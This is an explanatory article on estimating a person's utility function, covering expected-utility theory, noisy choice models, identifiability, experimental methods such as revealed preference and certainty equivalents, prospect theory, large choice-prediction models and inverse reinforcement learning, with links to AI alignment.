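# Inferring a person's utility function from behaviour and brain data

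## What a utility function is and what estimating one involves

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The idea goes back at least to 1738, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people weighing a gamble maximise the average of such a number, which may differ from the average amount of money. Nobody can observe another person's utility function directly, so estimating one means inferring it from things an observer can record, such as choices in an experiment, actions over time, clicks on a website or brain activity.

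Economists and psychologists have long been interested in inferring people's utility functions, and AI researchers now are too. *Utility Extraction*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry last updated in 2020, calls for a semi-automatic way to acquire people's preferences so that an advanced AI's goals do not diverge from human ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces much current practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, to the economic ideas of expected utility and revealed preference, the doctrine that people's choices show what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, denying that preferences adequately represent human values. Readers need the concepts below to follow either side.

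### From an ordering to numbers

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Bangkok. Any three increasing numbers assigned to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, such as 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 100, represent that ordering. These utilities are called ordinal because they represent only the order of the traveller's preferences.

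Ordinal utilities stop being useful when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better, although nothing about the person has changed.

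One can measure the distances between outcomes with gambles. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the ticket when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0, and she is indifferent somewhere in between. If she is indifferent at p = 3/4, setting u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives u(Bangkok) = 3/4, because the ticket is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. Another traveller with the same ordering might be indifferent at p = 0.05, which would mean that she finds Bangkok barely better than Amsterdam.

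### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

That procedure takes for granted that the traveller values a ticket at its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this follows from four conditions on her preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
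- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ordering, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third prize into both.

The continuity axiom implies that a small enough risk of death is acceptable for the sake of ten dollars, which can sound false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that people do take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

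The theorem states that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that she ranks lotteries by their expected u. The proof builds u much as the traveller's example did. By continuity, for every outcome X there is some probability at which she is indifferent between X and a ticket that gives her best outcome with that probability and her worst otherwise. That probability is u(X). Independence permits swapping each prize in any complicated lottery for its matching ticket. The lottery then reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. She prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

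The construction set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, but this choice was arbitrary. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent her preferences just as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. In general, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, because every lottery's expected utility changes in the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related like this. These changes preserve the ratios between differences in utility, so Bangkok is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The function has no natural zero, and it can't be used to compare two people's utilities. Two travellers could have identical preferences over every lottery even if one would love Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities but dislikes Cardiff least.

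The theorem guarantees that a suitable u exists, but does not establish whether the traveller calculates anything. It also applies only to people who satisfy the axioms, and experimenters have found that people often violate them, with independence a well-known example.

### Decisions that unfold over time

Most behaviour consists of sequences of actions rather than single choices from a menu. Researchers commonly model these sequences with a Markov decision process, and a very small example is enough to introduce its parts.

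Each year, a worker in an old job can stay or retrain. If she stays, she gets 1 unit of satisfaction that year and faces the same choice the next year. If she retrains, she gets 0 that year, then 2 a year indefinitely in a new job.

The two jobs are the states, and staying and retraining are the actions. In this example each action always leads to the same next state, but in general a transition function gives the probability of each next state. The reward function assigns a number to each step, here 1, 0 or 2. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward one year away is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward two years away by 0.81. A policy is a rule for what she does in each state, such as "retrain if still in the old job". The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total discounted reward she can expect from then on if she follows that policy.

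With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Retraining brings no reward this year, then a job worth 20 from next year, which discounts to 18, so she should retrain. With γ = 0.4, staying is worth about 1.67 and retraining about 1.33, so she should stay. In this problem, retraining is better when γ times the new job's yearly reward exceeds the old job's.

The outcome here is her whole career, and its utility is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. This is a substantive assumption about what people can want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise, because the worth of the act depends on something said earlier. The modeller would have to include the promise in the description of the state. A utility function over entire histories avoids this problem but has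 a different one, discussed below.

### Noisy choice

The theorem describes someone who never picks the worse lottery. Real people waver, so an estimator needs a choice model, an assumption about how utilities turn into actual choices. The most common one in machine learning is softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality. For two options it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(A) − u(B))))

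The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in utility between the options, and b sets how closely choice follows that difference. At b = 0 the person chooses at random. As b grows without limit, the probability that she takes the better option approaches 1. With the traveller's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 and b = 4, she picks Cardiff over Amsterdam 98% of the time, Bangkok over Amsterdam 95% of the time, and Cardiff over Bangkok only 73% of the time, so she errs most often when the error loses the least utility. (Some papers call b a temperature, which is confusing because raising it makes choices less noisy.) With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(b × its expected utility).

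For decisions over time, the same formula applies to the value of each action, assuming the person acts optimally afterwards. For the worker with γ = 0.9, retraining now is worth 18. Staying one more year and then retraining is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. With b = 1, the formula gives a 69% probability that she retrains this year.

Estimation uses the formula in reverse, working from choices to utilities. If the traveller picks Cardiff over Bangkok 73 times in 100, then b times the utility gap is roughly ln(73/27), or about 1. We can estimate only this product, not b and the gap separately, because a traveller with gaps twice as wide and half the b would make each choice with the same probability.

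Because the traveller's choices are inconsistent, an observer can measure the difference in utility between the two cities without offering her lotteries. If she took Cardiff every time, her choices would reveal which city she prefers but not by how much. The measurement is only as good as the assumption that her inconsistency is noise with this particular distribution.

### Identifiability and misspecification

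Suppose an observer sees the worker retrain, and knows that γ is 0.9, that the old job is worth 1 a year to her and a year of retraining 0, and that she chooses perfectly. The observer can infer that the new job is worth more than about 1.11 a year to her, but cannot tell whether it is worth 1.2, 2 or 50. Watching her make the same decision a thousand times would not help.

This is a failure of identifiability. A utility or reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this by treating a source of data as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would produce. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its actions.) If f(R₁) = f(R₂),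 no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. The source therefore divides reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and an observer can learn at most which group contains the true one.

How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for. Knowing the group is enough to predict the worker's decision or to make it for her. But suppose the course is lengthened to two years. Retraining is then worthwhile only if the new job is worth more than about 1.23 a year, so a worker who values it at 1.2 should stay and a worker who values it at 2 should still retrain. We can't distinguish these two workers from the old data. Skalse and Abate prove a general result for the standard choice models of their field, which is that the ambiguity does no harm while the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but there is no such guarantee once the environment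 changes.

A utility function is much harder to identify if it can be defined over whole histories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible interpretation is that she likes apples more. But a function that assigns utility 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to every other fits her behaviour just as well, and is useless for predicting what she will buy tomorrow. Ruling out such a function requires assumptions about what human utility functions look like, and these cannot be derived from her purchases.

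Misspecification is a different problem, in which the observer's choice model is wrong. A worker who values the new job at 2 a year but whose γ is 0.4 will stay in her current job. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the new job is worth at most 1.11 to her, mistaking her impatience for weak interest in the job. Further observations will only make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

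The example is fairly realistic. Skalse and Abate note that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant discount rate, while much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. They find that the standard models are robust to some kinds of error, but that even a mild mistake about the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their theorems concern what an estimator can guarantee in the worst case, so a particular study may do better, but its data alone will not show whether it has.

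### A summary of behaviour or something in the head

Calling the observer wrong about the impatient worker assumes that there is a fact about how much she values the new job, beyond what she does. People who use utility functions disagree about whether such a fact exists. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish behaviourists, who treat a utility function as a compact re-description of someone's choices, from mentalists. Mentalists think it represents something real in the person's psychology that explains the choices but, like an electron, is not directly observed.

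The two readings require different evidence. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that only choices should count as tests of an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On that view, a brain scan might help predict a person's next choice, but it could never show that her choices misrepresent her preferences, because her preferences are nothing beyond the pattern of her choices. If utility is a real mental quantity, then choices are evidence for it, but so is what people say, and physiological and neural measurements may be too. Dietrich and List, who take Gul and Pesendorfer as their main opponents, defend this second view partly by comparison with other sciences. Archaeologists, for example, study broken pots to test theories about the societies that used them.

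If preference just is choice, the completeness axiom holds automatically, because a person faced with two options must end up doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers in the area instead hold that preference is a judgement, in which case completeness can fail because a person may have no view on some pairs of options.

Mentalism does not by itself imply that economists should study the brain, however. Dietrich and List distinguish mental states from brain processes and reject the idea that economics should explain behaviour in terms of brain processes. A person could have real preferences even if no group of cells had activity that rose and fell with utility. The claim that such a group exists needs its own neural evidence.

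### Definitions and procedures

On either reading, we could define someone's utility function exactly and still have no way of finding it. Similarly, the definition of π determines the digit in decimal place 10^(10^100), but no known method could compute that digit on any computer that anyone could build. The place number alone, written out in full, has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A stronger example is the probability that a randomly generated program eventually stops. It is a definite number once we fix the programming language, but no algorithm can produce all its digits, even with unlimited time.

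A utility function can also be clearly defined but hard to compute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who prefers road networks on which some round trip through every city costs less than a set amount. Checking whether a network meets this condition means solving a version of the travelling salesperson problem. No known method does this quickly for every large network, so she might be unable to tell which of two networks she prefers.

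A definition of a person's utility function may not provide a way to estimate it. For example, her utility function could be defined as the one that best fits, under softmax choice, every decision she would make in every situation she could possibly face. That is a formal definition, or close to one, but nobody could collect those decisions. An estimation procedure has to start from data that someone can obtain, such as a hundred choices between each pair of cities, and return an approximate answer with the computing power available. Alignment researchers dispute whether a definition without such a procedure would count as progress.

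## Estimating utility from choices in experiments

An experimenter can decide which options a person faces and offer the same ones repeatedly. Economists and psychologists have used this control to test whether any utility function fits a person's choices, and then to measure how far apart the options are in utility.

### Whether any utility function fits

Suppose a shopper spends 12 coins on bread and cheese on each of two days. On Monday a loaf costs 1 coin and a cheese costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. She buys 6 loaves and 3 cheeses on Monday, then 3 loaves and 6 cheeses on Tuesday. Tuesday's basket would have cost 15 coins on Monday, and Monday's basket would have cost 15 on Tuesday, so she never turned down one basket for the other. Her purchases fit a utility function equal to the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses.

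Now suppose she buys 2 loaves and 5 cheeses on Monday, and 5 loaves and 2 cheeses on Tuesday. On each day, she could have bought the other day's basket for 9 coins. If she prefers more food to less, no utility function can produce both purchases, because each basket would need a higher utility than the other.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this test to any number of purchases. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if she bought A when she could have afforded B, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. If A is revealed preferred to B, GARP requires that she never buys B when A is cheaper. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function accounts for all of them.

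Usually many functions fit the same choices. The first shopper's purchases also fit a function that scores a basket by its cost at Monday's or Tuesday's prices, whichever is lower. The two functions give different rankings for some baskets she never chose between. The product function ranks 2 loaves and 2 cheeses above 9 loaves and no cheese (4 against 0), while the cost function ranks the 9 loaves higher (9 against 6). Observing her choices under more budgets would narrow the range of functions that fit.

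Few people pass the test exactly, so Afriat also proposed a score, the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, one shrinks every budget by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. The second shopper's contradiction disappears when her budget falls from 12 coins to 9, so her score is 0.75. Economists take this to mean that she wasted at most a quarter of her money by choosing inconsistently.

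In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) applied this score to an experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts along a budget line that the computer drew at random. Each round was a choice among gambles, because the computer later picked one round and one of its two accounts, each equally likely, and paid out the points in that account.

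The average score was 0.881. In a 2010 draft, Choi and colleagues reported that 45.2% of participants scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency, and that 22.8% of those had no violations. So roughly one participant in ten made choices that a utility function could fit exactly. Older participants scored about five percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes scored about three points lower than people with high incomes. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after adjustment for income, education and occupation.

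A high consistency score doesn't guarantee that the fitted function describes what someone wants. Choi and colleagues point out that a participant who puts every point in the same account in every round scores a perfect 1. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, and in many rounds hers is the more expensive one, so she could have had the same chance of a larger payment by choosing the other. To catch such choices, they added to each person's data a mirror image with the accounts and prices swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. They also note that people may be consistent because they follow a simple rule to cope with a complicated task, in which case the preference ordering their choices reveal may not be their true one.

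### Certainty equivalents

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds as good as a gamble. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, a coin flip between 0 and 100 has an expected utility of 0.5. If someone is indifferent between that coin flip and a sure 40, then u(40) = 0.5.

That gives one point on her utility curve. To draw the rest, an analyst can ask more questions or assume a shape, commonly a power function, u(x) = (x/100)^a. Here 0.4^a must equal 0.5, so a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 0.76. She gets as much utility from the first 40 as from the next 60.

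The analyst can test the assumed shape with more questions. The power function implies that she values a coin flip between 0 and 40 at 16. If she names 22, the power function is wrong, but the analyst has still learned that u(22) = 0.25.

A different question tests expected utility itself. If u(40) = 0.5, a coin flip between 40 and 100 has an expected utility of 0.75, and so does a 75% chance of 100 with nothing otherwise. She should value the two gambles equally, at about 68 if the power function is right. If she values them differently, expected utility can't explain the difference with any curve that has u(40) = 0.5.

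People need a reason to report their certainty equivalents honestly. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, the owner of a gamble names the lowest price at which she would sell it, and a computer draws another price at random. If the computer's price is higher, she sells at that price. Otherwise she keeps the gamble. Overstating her price can't get her a better deal, but it can make her miss a sale she would have liked.

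Another way to estimate utility is to offer a person a gamble many times on varying terms and treat the terms she accepts about half the time as her point of indifference. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee did this in 1951, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) recount in *Time Will Tell*. They used these points to work out utilities for some sums of money, then joined those utilities with straight lines. People shifted gradually from refusing to accepting, choosing the better option more often as the utility difference grew.

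### Utility differences from noisy choices

Random utility models use that gradual rise to estimate differences in utility. As with the traveller's choices between Cardiff and Bangkok, if someone picks A over B 73 times in 100, the estimated utility difference is about 1 under softmax choice with b fixed at 1. A hundred choices give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 1.44.

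A logit model estimates only b times the difference in utility between A and B, where b is larger when a person's choices are less noisy. The estimate therefore measures the difference relative to the noise. Suppose the same person sleeps badly and then picks A only 60 times in 100. The estimate drops to ln(60/40), or 0.41. Her preference for A may have weakened, or she may have become more careless, and it is impossible to tell which from these choices alone.

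Ratios of utility differences are easier to estimate. If she picks B over C 88 times in 100, the utility difference between B and C is ln(88/12), or about 2, which is twice the difference between A and B. This holds as long as her choices are equally noisy for both pairs. Money can also supply a unit. If she chooses A and B equally often when B is discounted by 3 coins, A is worth 3 coins more to her than B, whatever b is.

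Conclusions about people's preferences can depend on assumptions about the noise in their choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer cite an example in which economists analysed the same dataset in two ways. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility when the economists assumed equal noise in every choice, but expected utility did as well as any alternative when they let the noise vary between choices.

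Without some assumption about noise, choice frequencies don't even show which option has the higher utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between 1 token for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 tokens. A person's utility for x tokens is x^α, and α varies between occasions, with all values from 0.4 to 1.4 equally likely. She takes the gamble when α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that she prefers the sure token. But her average utility is about 0.05 higher for the gamble, because on some occasions its utility is much higher than the sure token's.

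However, that average depends on the example's convention of setting the utility of 1 token to 1 on every occasion. If an analyst set the utility of 20 tokens to 1 instead, her choices on each occasion would be the same, but the average would now favour the sure token, also by about 0.05. To average her preferences, the analyst needs some way of comparing how strong they are on different occasions, and her choices don't provide one.

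### Response times

How long a person takes to choose might help reveal her preferences. People usually decide faster when the options differ more in value, which psychologists call the chronometric effect. In 2021, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues published a method that uses this effect to recover preferences from noisy choices without assuming a distribution for the noise.

Suppose someone chooses A 60 times and B 40 times. Within the first second of a trial she has chosen A in 20 trials and B in 8, and within two seconds the counts are 45 and 25. If she has chosen A at least as often as B at every such cut-off, the theorem implies that her average utility for A is at least as high as for B. The proof assumes that she chooses faster when the utility difference is larger. Differences above any given size therefore favour A at least as often as B, so the average difference can't favour B.

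In symbols, if p is the share of choices for A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A-choices and B-choices that she makes within time t, the condition is

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every t.

If 25 of her 30 fastest choices were for B, the condition would fail, and the analyst could draw no conclusion from it. But the condition is still weak enough to be useful. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it recovers every preference correctly when the data come from a softmax model, any other model of this kind with symmetric noise, or a standard drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one of the options.

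With symmetric noise, response times can also reveal preferences between options that were never offered together. If she chooses C over A slowly and C over B quickly, A must be closer to C in utility, so she prefers A to B. The right measure of slowness here is a percentile of the times at which she chose C, not their average. The theorem uses the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is how often she chooses C. If she picks C over A 80% of the time, that is the 25th percentile, and if she picks C over B 90% of the time, it is the 11th.

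*Time Will Tell* thus replaces an assumption about noise with the assumption that people choose faster when the utility difference is larger. Independent noise in the response times doesn't undermine the inference, but someone who answers on impulse may choose quickly even when the utility difference is small.

Machine learning researchers have used the same idea to learn people's preferences. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) models each option's utility as a weighted sum of its features, with the utility difference between two options setting the average speed at which evidence builds up. An algorithm then fits the weights to choices and response times together. Response times matter most when someone picks the same option from a pair on every trial, since those choices show only that the utility difference is large compared with the noise.

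### Two experiments from choice to utility

Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues (2004), in *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control*, estimated a utility function from raw choices. Five people held the handle of a robot arm, which pushed against the hand in short pulses that differed in duration and peak force. In each trial, a person felt two pulses and then chose one to feel again. They were instructed to pick the one that took less effort.

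The researchers started with four reference pulses, from a weak one lasting 200 milliseconds to a strong one lasting 500. They compared each with pulses that had six other ratios of strength to duration, some short and strong and others long and weak. For each ratio, a program scaled the pulse up or down over 40 trials to find the size at which the person would choose it over the reference half the time. Joining these points gave an indifference curve, a line through pulses that the person found equally bad. Each person made 960 choices to produce four curves.

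Indifference curves rank the pulses but don't show how much worse one is than another. To measure this, the researchers found a smaller pulse that, when given twice in quick succession, felt as bad as one reference pulse. They assumed that two pulses are exactly twice as bad as one, so the smaller pulse had half the reference pulse's loss (the negative of utility). Along the line through the reference pulses, the loss grew approximately as (force × duration)^1.1, with a standard error of 0.15 on the exponent.

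No simple formula described the whole function. The researchers had considered that people might minimise total force, total squared force or peak force, but none of these fitted. For pulses longer than half a second, people accepted more force when the pulse lasted longer, and they preferred a two-second pulse to a one-second pulse. Körding and colleagues think this is because longer pulses built up more gradually, which gave people time to brace. A researcher who assumed one of the three formulas and estimated only its parameters would have missed this preference.

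The weak point is the assumption that the second pulse of a double pulse bothers people as much as the first. If it bothers them less, the true loss grows more slowly than estimated. We can't tell from the choices in this experiment whether it does.

Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, measured people's indifference curves for food. In about 500 trials over an hour, 24 people chose between bundles, each made up of a high-fat and a high-sugar milkshake in varying amounts. On average they drank what they had chosen in one trial out of five. The curves were orderly and didn't cross. As a check, participants also bid for the same bundles under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, and their bids correlated with the curves. The design closely follows one for monkeys, in which researchers can also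 record from single neurons.

### Allais, reversals and framing

In these two experiments people traded off quantities of familiar things. Other choices depart from expected utility in systematic ways. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with hypothetical sums in 1979. In their first problem, the options were:

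- 2,400 for certain
- a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second, they were:

- a 34% chance of 2,400
- a 33% chance of 2,500.

In the first problem 82% chose the sure 2,400, and in the second 83% chose the 33% chance of 2,500. With u(0) = 0, the first majority's choice implies that u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), and so 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500). The second majority's choice implies the reverse inequality. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, and under the independence axiom this removal shouldn't change which option a person prefers.

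Preference reversals are a problem for anyone who combines methods of estimating utility. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often choose a gamble with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. An experimenter who uses choices will conclude that the first gamble has higher utility, while one who uses certainty equivalents will conclude that the second does.

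A framing effect is a change in people's choices when only the wording of the options changes. In a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the same certain outcome, now worded as 400 deaths. A function from outcomes to numbers can't represent both preferences, because the outcomes are the same.

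### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's response was to change the model. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, and they weight probabilities unevenly. In the revised theory of 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted these functions to the median participant:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains

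The weighting function turns a 1% chance of a gain into a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance into 0.42 and a 99% chance into 0.91. This reproduces the Allais pattern. In the first problem, the 1% chance of nothing is weighted much more heavily than 1%, so the gamble has only 92% of the value of the sure 2,400. In the second problem, 33% and 34% have almost equal weights, 0.334 and 0.339, so the larger prize determines the choice.

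Probability weighting also changes the utility estimates. With these parameters, a person values a coin flip between 0 and 100 at about 37. An analyst who assumes expected utility will attribute this value entirely to the curvature of the person's utility function and estimate an exponent of 0.70, although the actual exponent is 0.88.

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to matter more than equal gains. Later estimates are mostly lower. In Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer's 2024 meta-analysis of 607 published estimates, the average was 1.96. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got about 1.3 from a smaller set of experiments. So it would be a mistake to build 2.25 into an estimator as a constant of human psychology.

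Prospect theory doesn't explain all the failures. It can describe the disease problem if the wording changes the reference point, but an analyst then has to know which reference point a person has adopted to work out how they value an outcome. One fixed set of values and weights also can't explain a preference reversal, because it would rank the two gambles in the same order for choices and prices. *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) varied the risk attached to payments at different dates. Expected utility with discounting worked well while every payment was risky, but it failed sharply once some were certain. Prospect theory couldn't explain the pattern either, which looked more like a direct preference for certainty.

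### Treating inconsistency as error

Another response is to keep the utility function and treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. According to the AI Alignment Forum entry on utility extraction, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen developed the first algorithms for learning a utility function from inconsistent behaviour. If an algorithm treats every choice as a firm constraint and a person picks A over B once and B over A later, it must set u(A) = u(B), and enough of these conflicts will make every outcome equally good. Nielsen and Jensen instead interpret inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying "true" utility function.

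This is reasonable for someone who picks A 73 times in 100, but it doesn't work for the Allais problems. Under expected utility, the difference between the two options is 0.34 u(2,400) − 0.33 u(2,500) in both problems. Softmax choice with the same b therefore predicts that the same share of people will choose the 2,400 option in both, but 82% chose it in the first problem and 17% in the second. An algorithm that treats this discrepancy as noise will return a compromise utility function that fits neither result.

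*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of people's inconsistency is like the Allais problems. Students at two Californian universities each faced 50 budgets, with three equally likely accounts instead of two. The paper calculated three versions of Afriat's score. The first allows any increasing utility function. The second also requires that the person never prefer an unambiguously worse gamble, for example by putting more in the more expensive of two accounts. The third requires expected utility. On the first version, 63.1% of students scored above 0.95, compared with 28.0% on the second and 16.1% on the third.

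For 85% of students, the shortfall from the first two requirements together was larger than the additional shortfall from requiring expected utility, which adds independence. So most of the departures came from the first two requirements. The 1992 version of prospect theory relaxes independence but still rules out choosing an unambiguously worse option, so it can't explain the larger part of the shortfall.

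This gives some support to treating inconsistency as error, since economists generally regard choosing an unambiguously worse gamble as a mistake. But Dembo and colleagues didn't show that the errors are random, and a student who always favours one account makes the same error every time. The result also depends on the task, since choosing a point on a graph leaves room for many small slips, whereas Allais designed his problems to expose violations of independence.

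### Models trained on large choice datasets

With enough data, a researcher can use a computer to search for the choice model. Peterson and colleagues did this in 2021 with people's choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained some neural networks that had to follow the form of expected utility or prospect theory, and others with more freedom. In the most accurate networks, the value of a gamble depended on the gamble it was paired with. This counts against any model that gives each gamble a fixed value, including expected utility and prospect theory.

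Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is a much broader model. They further trained one of Meta's Llama language models on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicts what a participant will do next from the transcript of the experiment so far. Binz and colleagues reported that it predicted new participants' behaviour better than existing cognitive models in almost every experiment they tested.

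Critics have disputed how far this accuracy extends and what it means. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compares Centaur with models built for particular tasks. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model on a gambling task from its training data, but did worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in that data. In this test, people have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. When Centaur took the test itself, it kept using old rules more than people do. Predicting a person's next choice from her real history is easier than behaving like her throughout a task, because her real choices keep correcting the model.

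*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average error was 0.51 on a task in which people make two choices in a row to earn rewards. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to the person's actual choice, so 0.51 corresponds to a probability of about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper distinguishes producing outputs like people's from sharing the constraints that theories of human learning propose. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and could in principle be fitted to behaviour that isn't human. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) grants that such models may become increasingly accurate, but argues that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, which is completing a story about someone else.

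These objections concern Centaur as a theory of the mind. Estimating utility would still be a problem even if Centaur predicted the probability of every choice perfectly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that choice frequencies alone can't establish which option has the higher utility, even when the probabilities are known exactly. A perfect predictor would also reproduce the Allais pattern, the preference reversals and both answers to the disease problem, but its predictions wouldn't determine which of them to build a utility function from. The same difficulty arises for behaviour over many steps when an observer doesn't know a person's biases.

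An accurate predictor of choices can still help an analyst detect a bad utility estimate. If a neural network predicts choices much better than a softmax model with a fitted utility function, the network has found regularities that the softmax model treats as noise. The analyst can then look for the choices where the two models disagree most, as Peterson and colleagues did with prospect theory, and revise the choice model before trusting its utility estimates.

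## Estimating rewards from sequences of actions

Many actions are worthwhile only because of what they lead to. A person who walks to a bus stop in the rain probably doesn't enjoy the walk, and an observer who treated each step as a separate choice would misread her preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function under which the whole sequence of actions makes sense. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward function and searches for a good policy.

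AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) mentions several uses of inverse reinforcement learning, including teaching machines a task from demonstrations, studying animal behaviour and eliciting people's preferences. A program that only has to drive well can use any reward function that leads to good driving, but someone who wants to know what a driver cares about has to find the driver's own reward function.

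### From an optimal policy to a reward function

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) starts with the simplest case, in which the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the person's whole policy, and that policy is optimal.

Take a museum with three rooms in a row. Each minute a visitor goes left or right, and she stays where she is if she goes left in room 1 or right in room 3. One visitor always goes right, so she ends up in room 3 and remains there. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be her rewards for a minute in each room, with γ = 0.9 per minute. Under her policy, being in room 3 is worth R₃ + 0.9R₃ + … = 10R₃. Room 2 is worth R₂ + 9R₃, and room 1 is worth R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃. Her policy is optimal if going right never leads to a less valuable room than going left would. This simplifies to two conditions:

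R₃ ≥ R₂ and 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃ ≥ R₁

For any finite set of states, the general condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out, is

(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Here R lists the rewards, P* is the table of transition probabilities under the person's own actions, and P_a is the table for the alternative. The middle factor turns rewards into long-run values.

Many reward functions meet the conditions in the museum example. She might get 1 a minute in room 3 and nothing elsewhere, or 0.9 in room 1, 0 in room 2 and 1 in room 3. She might also get 0 everywhere, which fits every policy in every environment because a person who cares about nothing has no reason to avoid any policy.

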